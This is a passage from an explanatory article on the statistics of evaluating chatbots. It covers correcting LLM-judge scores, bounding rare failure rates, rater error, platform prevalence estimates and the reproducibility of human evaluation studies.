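Some corrections need more ratings than others. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing, uses the judge's separate error rates on good and bad answers. If q₁ is the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts and q₀ is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects, then:

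estimated score = (judge's score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the true rates of 97.5% and 60%, this gives exactly 80%. But the team has to estimate q₀ from only 16 unacceptable answers in the sample. The judge rejected nine of them, which gives an estimated score of 78.4%. If it had rejected ten, the estimate would have been 80.7%. The same change would move the PPI++ estimate by only 0.7 points.

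Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples, plain PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. They also ran simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which people rated about 20, 100 or 200. When the judge was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. On the Arena votes, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them almost useless.

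*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the model's score and the judge's error rates together. It limits the error rates to a plausible range, a 75% Bayesian interval based on the human ratings. If the judge rejected nine of 16 unacceptable answers, q₀ would have to be between about 42% and 69%.

This prevents implausible error rates from distorting the score, but it creates some bias whenever the true rate is outside the range. Shen and colleagues accept this bias to reduce random error. Their method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) than comparable methods, with the largest gains when ratings were scarce. Collecting 10% more ratings would reduce error by about the same 9%. PPI++ is simpler and doesn't depend on choosing a range, so it seems the better default unless ratings are very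 scarce.

### A correction borrowed from another model

Having people rate a new sample for every model is expensive, so a team might measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. This works if the judge's error rates are the same for every model's outputs. The Rogan–Gladen formula can use error rates measured on another model, but PPI++ needs human ratings of each model's own outputs.

Suppose the chatbot's new version also has a true score of 80%, but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge accepts 60% of them instead of 40%. The judge's score for the new version is 90%, compared with 86% for the old one. Applying the old error rates corrects the 90% to 87%, so the new version appears 7 points better, although the two are equally good. The correction enlarges the judge's 4-point mistake because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is only 0.575.

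Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors like this with real models. The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers, using two language models as judges. The table gives Gemma 3's lead in percentage points:

| Method | Maths, Mistral Large as judge | Maths, Gemma 4 31B as judge | Biology, Mistral Large as judge | Biology, Gemma 4 31B as judge |
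|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both the uncorrected scores and the shared correction put Qwen ahead in all four cases, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ did much better, though it exaggerated Gemma 3's lead in biology. The judges were especially poor at marking Gemma 3's biology answers. Mistral Large, for example, had a q₀ + q₁ − 1 of only 0.09, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect marking.

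Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model, along with the difference between models. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing a correction between models, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still gave a confident wrong answer. Checking the difference also requires labels for each model, which is much of the work that sharing a correction would avoid.

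A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed an example in which a new instruction made a model's feedback better but shorter, and the judge gave higher scores to longer text. The judge's scores barely changed (−0.08 points out of 25), even though its agreement with people was 0.83. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels for each version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, close to the true 1.5, because people had rated both versions.

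### Judges that are reliable only on some outputs

A judge may be good at checking facts and bad at judging tone. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. An evaluator can have people rate more of the outputs where the judge is weak.

In Kim's example, a judge scores two groups of 500 outputs, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. If people rate 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second, those 94 ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings without the judge. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 ratings. The saving is larger when the judge's reliability varies more between groups, but it was only 12.9% with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% with 0.6 and 0.3. A team with only a rough idea of where its judge is weak therefore loses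 little by sampling evenly.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) suggests ignoring the judge where it is misleading. If the judge's scores rise with human ratings on short answers but fall as human ratings rise on long ones, the overall correlation could be zero, and PPI++ would make no use of the judge. Xu and Sun's method uses the human labels to find where the judge is informative and applies the correction only to those outputs. In a simplified mathematical example, PPI++ gave no improvement, while using about half of the predictions reduced the variance by up to 16%.

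Shen and colleagues instead group outputs by how confident the judge is and estimate a separate error rate for each group. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative they tested. Grouping leaves fewer human ratings for estimating each error rate, so the limits on those rates matter more.

### Choosing which outputs people rate

The corrections above assume that people rate a random sample, or at least one where each item's probability of being included is known. Leaderboards often depart from random sampling on purpose by collecting more votes on closely matched models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPI to this case by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models. In simulations, this method reduced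 evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. The paper also proves that unless the judge is perfect, the platform has to keep choosing some pairs at random, however many votes it has collected.

A team that only wants to know whether its judge is reliable can use a different method to choose which outputs people rate. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use other language models as stand-ins for people. Their program draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models on each. People then rate only the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement on the full set.

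Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, the method's estimates of how closely the judge agreed with people had 18.7% less error than estimates from random selection, which means it needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when the team only had to decide whether the judge was good enough to use. For that decision, the method beat random selection 65% of the time.

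The method works only if the judge's disagreements with other models resemble its disagreements with people. If all the models rate the same confident but false answers as correct, a subset can seem typical based on their ratings and still contain too few of those answers. Unell and colleagues also give up the guarantee that the estimate is right on average to reduce its typical error. If the same ratings will be used to correct the chatbot's score, a plain random sample is safer because the correction depends on random sampling.

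## Can a small sample show that serious failures are rare?

If people rate 100 random answers and find no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, they would have to rate about 3,000 answers, find no dangerous ones, and make almost no rating mistakes.

The textbook interval is useless here, because with no failures it runs from 0% to 0%. Suppose instead that a share p of all answers is dangerous. Each random answer is then safe with probability 1 − p, and all n answers in a sample are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes a clean sample only 5% likely:

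(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about an operation with no recorded complications. The table uses the prices from the first section:

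| Answers rated, none dangerous | 95% upper limit | Cost with crowd workers | Cost with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $29 | $1,667 |
| 300 | 1% | $86 | $5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $857 | $50,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $8,571 | $500,000 |

(The exact interval described earlier has a slightly higher limit, 3.6% for 100 answers, because it divides the 5% between its two ends.)

The limit is barely lower if the team only cares about its existing 2,000 answers. When a sample of 100 contains no dangerous answers, the limit is 57 dangerous answers among the 2,000. If ten of the 2,000 are dangerous, the team would have to rate about 517 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

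A chatbot's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, only 22% of samples of 3,000 will contain no failures. At 1 in 10,000, about a quarter of samples will still contain a failure. One failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to allow for one needs about 4,700 ratings to show the same limit.

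### An upper limit is not an estimate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes comparing two safe-looking models by sampling 2,000 outputs from each. Researchers typically find no failures in either sample. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.15% for both models, so researchers can't tell whether fine-tuning (extra training) made failures rarer.

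Estimating a failure rate requires observing some failures. With k failures, the standard error is roughly the rate divided by √k, so estimating a rate of 0.1% to within half its value takes about 15 failures, or 15,000 outputs. The paper proposes making the failure more common by reversing fine-tuning's effect on the model's word choices, measuring the higher rate, and estimating the original rate from it. This requires far fewer outputs, but the estimate then depends on how well the researchers can predict the rate in one setting from the rate in another.

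Prior knowledge can also be combined with a sample to estimate the failure rate, instead of only setting a limit on it. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) considered a new screening test that had given no false positives in 13,000 newborns. They treated their prior belief as equivalent to having already seen one false positive in 1,000 tests, which gave an updated rate of 1 in 14,000. With the same prior, 100 clean chatbot answers would only change the estimated failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,100, so the estimate would still come almost entirely from the prior.

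A small sample with no dangerous answers is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe, because a chatbot that rarely gives dangerous answers would produce such a sample almost as often as a perfectly safe one. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, about 90% of random samples of 100 will contain no dangerous answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any scoring rule, there is a harm rate below which finding no failures in a feasible number of independent trials isn't informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Counting borderline answers as failures makes failures common enough to measure, but the sample then measures how common borderline answers are.

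### Raters' mistakes

The calculations so far assume that raters recognise every dangerous answer and never fail a good one. Suppose they catch a share s of the bad answers and wrongly fail a share f of the good ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this formula for automatic judges, and it holds for people too:

observed failure rate = f + (s − f) × true failure rate

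If raters catch every serious failure but also wrongly fail 1% of good answers, a true failure rate of 0.1% appears as about 1.1%, and ten in eleven of the reported failures are false alarms. If a new version of the chatbot halves the true rate, the observed rate falls only to about 1.05%. Detecting that improvement with 80% power would take about 47,000 ratings of each version from perfect raters, and about 680,000 from these raters.

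A team can subtract the false alarms, much as it would correct an automatic judge, but only if it knows f, the share of good answers that raters fail, very precisely. If experts check 1,000 good answers and find that raters failed ten of them, f could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, a range 13 times as wide as the true failure rate.

Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose raters mark 10,000 answers, and experts have checked their marks on 1,000 good answers and 50 bad ones, giving an f of 1% and an s of 90%. To certify a failure rate below 1%, the observed rate has to be under about 1.3%, which a good chatbot can achieve. To certify a rate below 0.1%, the observed rate has to be under about 0.5%, but even a perfect chatbot would have an observed rate of about 1%, so it would usually fail. Having raters mark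 more answers wouldn't fix this unless experts also checked more of their marks.

Raters also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If raters catch a share s of dangerous answers, the upper limit from the rule of three becomes 3/(n × s). If they catch 60% and find no dangerous answers in a sample of 100, the upper limit is 5%.

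### Second reviews

The usual way to remove false alarms is to have a second person review every output that the first rater failed. Suppose 0.1% of a sample of 3,000 answers are dangerous. Raters who catch all of these but wrongly fail 1% of good answers would flag three dangerous answers and about 30 good ones. If the second reviewers have the same error rate, and their mistakes are independent of the first raters', 33 extra ratings would reduce the false alarms from 30 to an average of 0.3. In practice the reduction is smaller because raters tend to make the same mistakes. For example, an answer that quotes a threat may look dangerous to both people.

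A second person who reviews only the flagged answers can't catch the dangerous ones that the first rater passed, and may wrongly clear some that the first rater flagged. If each person catches 80% of dangerous answers, the two together confirm only 64%. A third person who settles disagreements raises this to 77%, but further reviews can't raise it above the first rater's 80%.

Meta checks its content moderation in a similar way. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of the posts the company has acted on, and that sometimes two people label each post and a third breaks ties. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct decisions on Facebook at around 91%. That figure doesn't measure how many violating posts Meta missed, because those posts were never in the sample.

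### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations

To find out what a filter misses, people have to rate some of the outputs it didn't flag. Suppose a chatbot has had 100,000 conversations and an automatic filter flags 1,000 of them as possibly harmful. People rate 200 flagged conversations and 200 unflagged ones, choosing both at random:

| | Conversations | Rated | Bad | Estimated total | 95% range |
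|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 | about 240 to 370 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 1,470 |

The filter makes it much easier to find bad conversations. If there are only 300 in total, a simple random sample of 400 would contain about one of them. But the estimate of the total is still very uncertain, almost entirely because of the unflagged group. Each rated conversation in that group counts as 495 in the estimate, so a single bad one would have raised the total from 300 to 795. The filter might be catching every bad conversation or only about one in six.

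With 800 more ratings, the team could finish rating the flagged group, which would give the exact number of serious failures there but leave the upper limit for the unflagged group at 1,470. If it instead rates 800 more unflagged conversations and finds no serious failures, that limit falls to about 300.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) shows that estimating a rare failure rate precisely can take many ratings. A language model labelled conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as toxic or non-toxic. A second automatic check flagged doubtful labels for people to review, leaving 122,883 conversations unflagged. Reviewers checked 4,800 of these that the model had labelled non-toxic and found four toxic ones (0.08%). If nearly all of the unflagged conversations were labelled non-toxic, about 100 of them were actually toxic,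 with a 95% range of roughly 30 to 260.

The range is far wider with few ratings. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used two automatic detectors to find users mistreating a chatbot. A person checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four of them, or 13.8%, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. This is enough to show that the detectors miss a lot, but the interval is too wide to tell how much.

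A filter can also discard serious cases even when it works fairly well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might disempower its users, for example by distorting their judgement. A cheap model screened out 78.4% of conversations before a more expensive one classified the rest. The researchers also ran the expensive model on all 5,000 conversations in a test set and found that the screener had discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe warning signs. That figure excludes cases that both models missed, because people didn't label the conversations.

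*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, combined targeted and random checks. Psychologists reviewed one batch of conversations that a language model had flagged but the safety classifier hadn't. Clinicians also read a random 600 of the 20,000 without seeing the automatic verdicts. They looked for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury and checked whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources.

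The study reports a rule-of-three upper limit on the rate of missed cases. For 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5%, or 100 of the 20,000. The 0.5% is a share of all conversations, including those with no risk. If only 200 of the 20,000 involved a risk of self-harm, half of them could have been missed without the rate exceeding the limit.

### Published estimates of rare violations

Social media companies regularly estimate rates well below 1%. They report prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) explains that it samples views, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. The estimate includes harmful posts that nobody had detected or reported.

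Meta estimates that violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15% to 0.16% at the end of 2025, and attributes the increase to real-world events. But changes in how reviewers label samples have moved its estimates by similar amounts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because of changes to reviewer training and workflows. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives largely the same explanation for several increases in that quarter. Meta also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence, which makes comparisons between 2025 and 2026 less certain.

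YouTube publishes a similar figure, and Google commissioned a statistician to assess it. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, reports a rate of 0.18% for early 2021, with a margin of ±0.01 points. YouTube sorts views into groups by an automatic risk score, and trained reviewers rate a random sample from each group every day. Barnett illustrates the method with an invented population and 4,000 ratings:

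| Risk group | Share of views | Violation rate | Views rated | Share of all violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 20% |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 25% |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 584 | 25% |
| High | 1% | 5% | 256 | 25% |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 5% |

The lowest-risk group has only a fifth of the violations, but receives half of the ratings and still contributes half of the variance. The standard error for one day is 0.054 points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Averaging 91 such days gives a margin of ±0.011 points, close to the published one, but requires 364,000 ratings.

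Pinterest goes further by basing each item's chance of selection on its views and risk score, then weighting the results to correct for the unequal chances. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. Precision improves by less than that because items with low risk scores get large weights, and a few such items can change the estimate substantially when violations are very rare. At Pinterest, a language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, and people check a random subset. Dobi and colleagues add that more labels don't make the estimate more trustworthy when the main problem is how to interpret the policy.

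### What a small sample can find

A few hundred ratings can measure a failure rate of a few percent. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state of mind, people rated 360 safety cases and found 13 failures. That is 3.6%, with an interval from 1.9% to 6.1%, so a failure rate of 10% is very unlikely. However, the sample was too small to compare different sets of instructions. One set led to six failures in 72 cases and another to one in 72, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points.

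Small samples are also good for discovering common types of failure. A random sample of 100 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one example of a type that affects 5% of answers, and a 63% chance for a type that affects 1%.

Raters may not recognise a new type of failure from one example. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that its auditing process will reliably notice a new type only if it appears at least ten times. A type has to affect about 0.8% of answers to have a 95% chance of appearing at least ten times in a sample of 2,000. For auditors to have a 95% chance of noticing all of ten such types, each has to affect about 1% of answers.

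Even a few failures can show a team where to look for more. In three of the four toxic conversations that the GitHub reviewers found, people had disagreed over a problem report or a proposed code change that was then closed without a resolution. A team could search for more conversations of that kind, as long as it excludes them from its estimate of the overall rate.

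## How large are human evaluations in practice, and do they give the same result when repeated?

In recent studies of AI-written text, three people typically rated 170 outputs. When other labs repeated older published evaluations with new raters, only half of the repeats ranked the systems in the original order. Most published evaluations are impossible to repeat because the authors left out basic details and often no longer have them.

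Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, searched 9,172 papers from language technology conferences held between 2023 and 2025. They used language models to find 1,891 that appeared to include human evaluation of longer generated text, such as summaries, stories or dialogue. They sampled 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, discarded 72 that didn't qualify, and checked the other 284 by hand for 20 details a paper could report.

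The number of outputs rated ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170. Some of the items counted were sets of outputs that raters compared with each other. Three raters was the most common number, followed by two. About 15% of papers didn't give the number of outputs, and 23% didn't give the number of raters. About 46% reported inter-rater agreement, but only about 10% reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval. None used a power calculation to choose the sample size.

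These percentages come from a sample, so the 46% has a margin of about ±6 points. An appendix lists standard errors of only about 0.1 points, apparently because the calculation divides by the square root of the number of bootstrap draws, which is unrelated to the number of papers people read. The coders also gave credit for any information on a point, however little, so actual reporting is probably worse than the percentages suggest.

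In the running example, rating 170 of the 2,000 answers gives a margin of ±5.8 points from sampling alone. If three raters share the work and differ in severity as much as assumed earlier, the margin is ±8.1 points. A study that rates two chatbots' answers to the same 170 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 8 points.

Samples may have grown since 2019, when most comparisons in Card and colleagues' survey used 100 outputs or fewer, but the two surveys cover different kinds of papers. Increasing a sample from 100 outputs to 170 also narrows the margin of sampling error by only about a quarter.

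Mei and colleagues didn't record how researchers chose the outputs, so the best figure is still from Ruan and colleagues' review, in which 39% of the papers that used part of a dataset didn't explain the choice.

### The shift towards automatic judges

The share of text generation papers that use human evaluation is falling. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers published from 2020 to 2025, then analysed the 3,334 that covered the 30 most common text generation tasks. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

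The counts in Mei and colleagues' survey also show that the share of long-text papers with human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. But the number of long-text papers with human evaluation nearly doubled, from 446 to 872, because far more researchers were working on long text.

Automatic judges don't seem to be simply replacing human raters. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an automatic judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. But only 254 of the 679 papers with a judge (37%) explicitly compared it with people.

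### How many evaluations can be repeated

ReproHum, a UK-funded project with partner labs in several countries, set out to repeat published human evaluations to learn what makes them reproducible. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it was to find suitable studies. The team began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and had 116 left after excluding those that had no new human evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or would cost over $2,000 to repeat.

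Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers had enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. The number of raters was unclear in 59. The researchers emailed every paper's authors, and 39% replied. Many who replied couldn't help, most often because they had left the job, usually a graduate student position, and nobody had kept the files. After several rounds of questions, the researchers had complete details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13%.

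In a second check, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) drew 20 papers at random from a larger set and looked only for public information, as they report in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*. They found both the outputs and the form that raters had filled in for one paper (5%). The 95% interval for one in 20 runs from about 1% to 24%, so this check alone only weakly supports the first estimate. With help from the papers' authors, they put the repeatable share at about 20%.

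Newer papers may be somewhat better documented. In the random check, detailed instructions for raters were available for only 3 of 26 experiments, while 52% of the papers that Mei and colleagues coded included task guidelines. But Mei and colleagues used a much looser standard.

### How far scores and rankings moved

ReproHum's partner labs published many of their repeats through ReproNLP, a yearly exercise in which several teams rerun the same evaluations. The 2025 round is probably the last. The AI systems in these evaluations date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are useful as evidence about human rating rather than about current systems.

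The organisers measure how far scores moved using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), adjusted for small numbers of studies. They first shift the rating scale to start at zero. With two studies, the result is almost exactly the gap between the scores as a percentage of their average. For example, one system scored 4.71 out of 5 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. These become 3.71 and 2.85 on the shifted scale, a variation of 26%. The organisers call variation of up to about 10% good, 10% to 30% medium, and anything higher poor.

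*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) pools 26 results from 2023 to 2025, each for one quality that people judged. By those thresholds, 8 were good, 13 medium and 5 poor. The table shows some of them, with details from *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024). Where two labs repeated a study, the last column gives both results.

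| What people judged | Raters per study | Variation in scores | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of translated summaries | 7 | 1% | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase is closest in meaning | 120 in the repeats | 4% | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 26% | 3 of 3 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2 | 27% | 3 of 3; 3 of 3 |
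| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 28% | 3 of 3; 1 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences keep their meaning | 6 | 30% | 6 of 15 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 | 56% | 12 of 21; 18 of 21 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 59% | 1 of 3 |
| Number of repetitions in a text | 2 | 150% | 11 of 15 |

Repeats reproduced the rankings of systems better than their scores. Partner labs completed 22 repeats in 2024 and 2025, and 11 of those repeats kept every pair of systems in the original order. Across all 22, 116 of 154 pairs (75%) kept their order, compared with about half expected from random rankings. None of the repeats from 2020 to 2022 that Belz and colleagues reviewed in *Non-Repeatable Experiments* reproduced the full set of rankings.

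Two labs repeated the readability study and ranked the systems in the same order as the original, but their scores differed. The system that originally scored 4.71 got 4.52 from one lab and 3.85 from the other. A team choosing the best system would have made the same choice from any of the three studies, but a team that required a score of 4.5 would have rejected this system based on the 3.85 score.

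The variation measure can also exaggerate differences between studies. In the study of repetitions, the original raters found none in three systems' outputs, while the new raters found 13, 9 and 10. Any change from zero, even to one, gives a variation of about 199%. The new raters were clearly stricter, since they found roughly twice as many repetitions in the two worst systems, but the same two systems were worst in both studies.

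### Why repeats fail

ReproHum asked authors for the outputs that the original raters had seen, so that new people could rate them. Where both groups rated the same outputs, the random choice of outputs can't explain why the scores changed. Rating more outputs would still average out noise in the ratings, but it would fix only some of the failures to reproduce the original results.

When two systems are nearly tied, small samples are the most likely reason that repeated evaluations disagree. In one study, raters ranked the outputs of two summarisation systems first or second. The average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 in the original study and 1.27 and 1.33 in one repeat, but another repeat reversed the order, at 1.49 and 1.46. Each study had only about 65 comparisons, so two equally good systems would typically differ by about 0.12 by chance. The original gap of 0.19 wasn't statistically significant.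 If that is the true gap, about 215 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

Other changes are too large for this explanation. In the study of factual errors, two people checked about 300 scientific definitions from three systems, and two new raters did the same in the repeat. Both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions in the original study, compared with 57%, 51% and 54% in the repeat. The new raters apparently had a different idea of what counts as an error, or checked less carefully. Rating more definitions would only have measured each pair's opinion more precisely.

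Belz and colleagues also had language models do this task in 2025. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the definitions, the same order as in the original study. The researchers take this as a sign that the original result is closer to the truth, but they stress that the new raters may have been unusual. This is fairly weak evidence, because language models can share mistakes with each other and with the original raters.

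Using more raters should help with this kind of failure. Of the 14 pooled results from studies with seven or more raters, 13 had a variation below 23%. Many of those studies also gave people easy tasks, such as picking the better of two texts, so the number of raters may not be the only reason for the low variation. One study with only three raters, who used a three-option scale, had a variation below 10% on all three qualities it measured.

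When the original instructions are missing, it is harder to tell whether a change in instructions caused a different result, because nobody can compare the old ones with the new. When details were unclear, ReproHum's organisers agreed on a solution that both labs then used, which could make the two repeats resemble each other more than they resemble the original. In a comparison of how fluent different systems' texts were, the two repeats had a correlation of 0.75 with each other, but −0.36 and 0.07 with the original. The original raters called 33% to 40% of comparisons ties, compared with 19% to 23% in one repeat. A different instruction about when to call a tie could produce that pattern, but so could different raters, and a larger sample can't show which explanation is right.

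Some original studies also contained mistakes. ReproHum first chose six experiments to repeat, and Belz and colleagues found flaws in five of them. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* later reported problems in at least one experiment from every paper the project had selected. Some researchers had loaded the wrong outputs for people to rate, excluded participants without a rule set in advance, or published numbers that didn't match their data. A larger sample would not correct for showing raters the wrong outputs. For the fact-checking explanations in the table, two labs recalculated the original scores from the raw responses, and their results differed from the published numbers and from each other.

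### What small hand-graded samples support in 2026

Recent work still relies on small hand-graded samples, sometimes for good reason. To check whether their language models had missed any human evaluations, Mei and colleagues read a random 50 of the 1,729 long-text papers that the models had rejected. Three of the 50 did contain one, which is 6%, with an interval from about 2% to 16%, so the models probably missed between 35 and 280 papers. Fifty papers are enough to show that most rejections were correct, but not to estimate the number of missed papers precisely.

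Yang and colleagues did a similar check on 120 papers that their models had rejected as not being about text generation. Two people read each paper, and both agreed with the rejection in 117 cases. The other three are 2.5% of the sample, with an interval of about 1% to 7%.

Studies of automatic judges also tend to use a few hundred outputs. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared two automatic judges with the combined human score. With 300 responses, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.58, or somewhat wider if responses to the same question resemble each other. This is precise enough to distinguish a judge whose scores correlate moderately with human scores from one whose scores hardly correlate with them.

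It wouldn't support detailed claims about one subject area. If only 30 of the responses were about medicine, the interval for those would run from about 0.17 to 0.73. The analysis also doesn't use the raters' identities, so it can't show how much of the disagreement between judges and people comes from some raters being stricter than others.

### What a report has to state

Published standards already cover most of what a reader needs to know. Mei and colleagues recommend their 20 criteria as a starting point and expect most studies to report about 15 or 16 of them, since some won't apply, but the median paper reported seven. ReproHum's labs fill in the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), which records details of each experiment such as the number of raters, the response options and the quality being judged.

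The next table adds some items that matter specifically when people rate only a sample. The percentages are Mei and colleagues' figures, where they give one:

| What to state | Why a reader needs it | Papers that state it |
|---|---|---|
| The full set, its size and anything left out | To know which outputs the score describes | – |
| How the outputs were picked, with any unequal chances | To judge bias and check the weighting | – |
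| Number of outputs rated | To calculate the sampling error | 85% |
| Number of raters | To judge the error from rater severity | 77% |
| Ratings per output, and who rated which model | To see whether severity cancels out of comparisons | – |
| Where the raters came from | To know whose opinion the score represents | 35% |
| Instructions to raters | To know what "acceptable" meant | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | To judge how noisy single ratings are | 46% |
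| How disagreements were settled | To tell an average from a majority vote | 31% |
| Ratings removed afterwards | To check that exclusions didn't favour a result | 6% |
| A standard error or confidence interval | To see how precise the score is | 10% |

The 6% for removed ratings looks worse than it is because some researchers had none to remove, though they could have said so briefly.

For the chatbot, a team could report this information in a few sentences: "We drew a simple random sample of 100 from all 2,000 answers given in March, counting error messages as unacceptable. Three customer service staff each rated about a third of the sample, assigned at random. They accepted 84% (95% Wilson interval 76% to 90%, sampling error only). A second person rated 20 of the answers and agreed with the first rating on 18." The instructions and individual ratings could go in an appendix.

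Mei and colleagues wrote an example paragraph based on their survey. It gives their coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, but their methods section gives 81%. A checklist that covers only whether a paper reports agreement wouldn't catch this slip. Mei and colleagues also note that authors fill in conference checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers about problems with evaluation, published from 1981 to 2024, and sorted the problems into 22 types. Institutional checklists don't explicitly address many of these. The remedies they collect from earlier work include registering the plan before the study, testing it on a small pilot, and publishing results for individual outputs. Individual ratings are especially useful because readers can calculate agreement, rater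 severity and confidence intervals even if the paper doesn't report them. They also allowed the two labs to discover that they couldn't reproduce the published scores for the fact-checking explanations.
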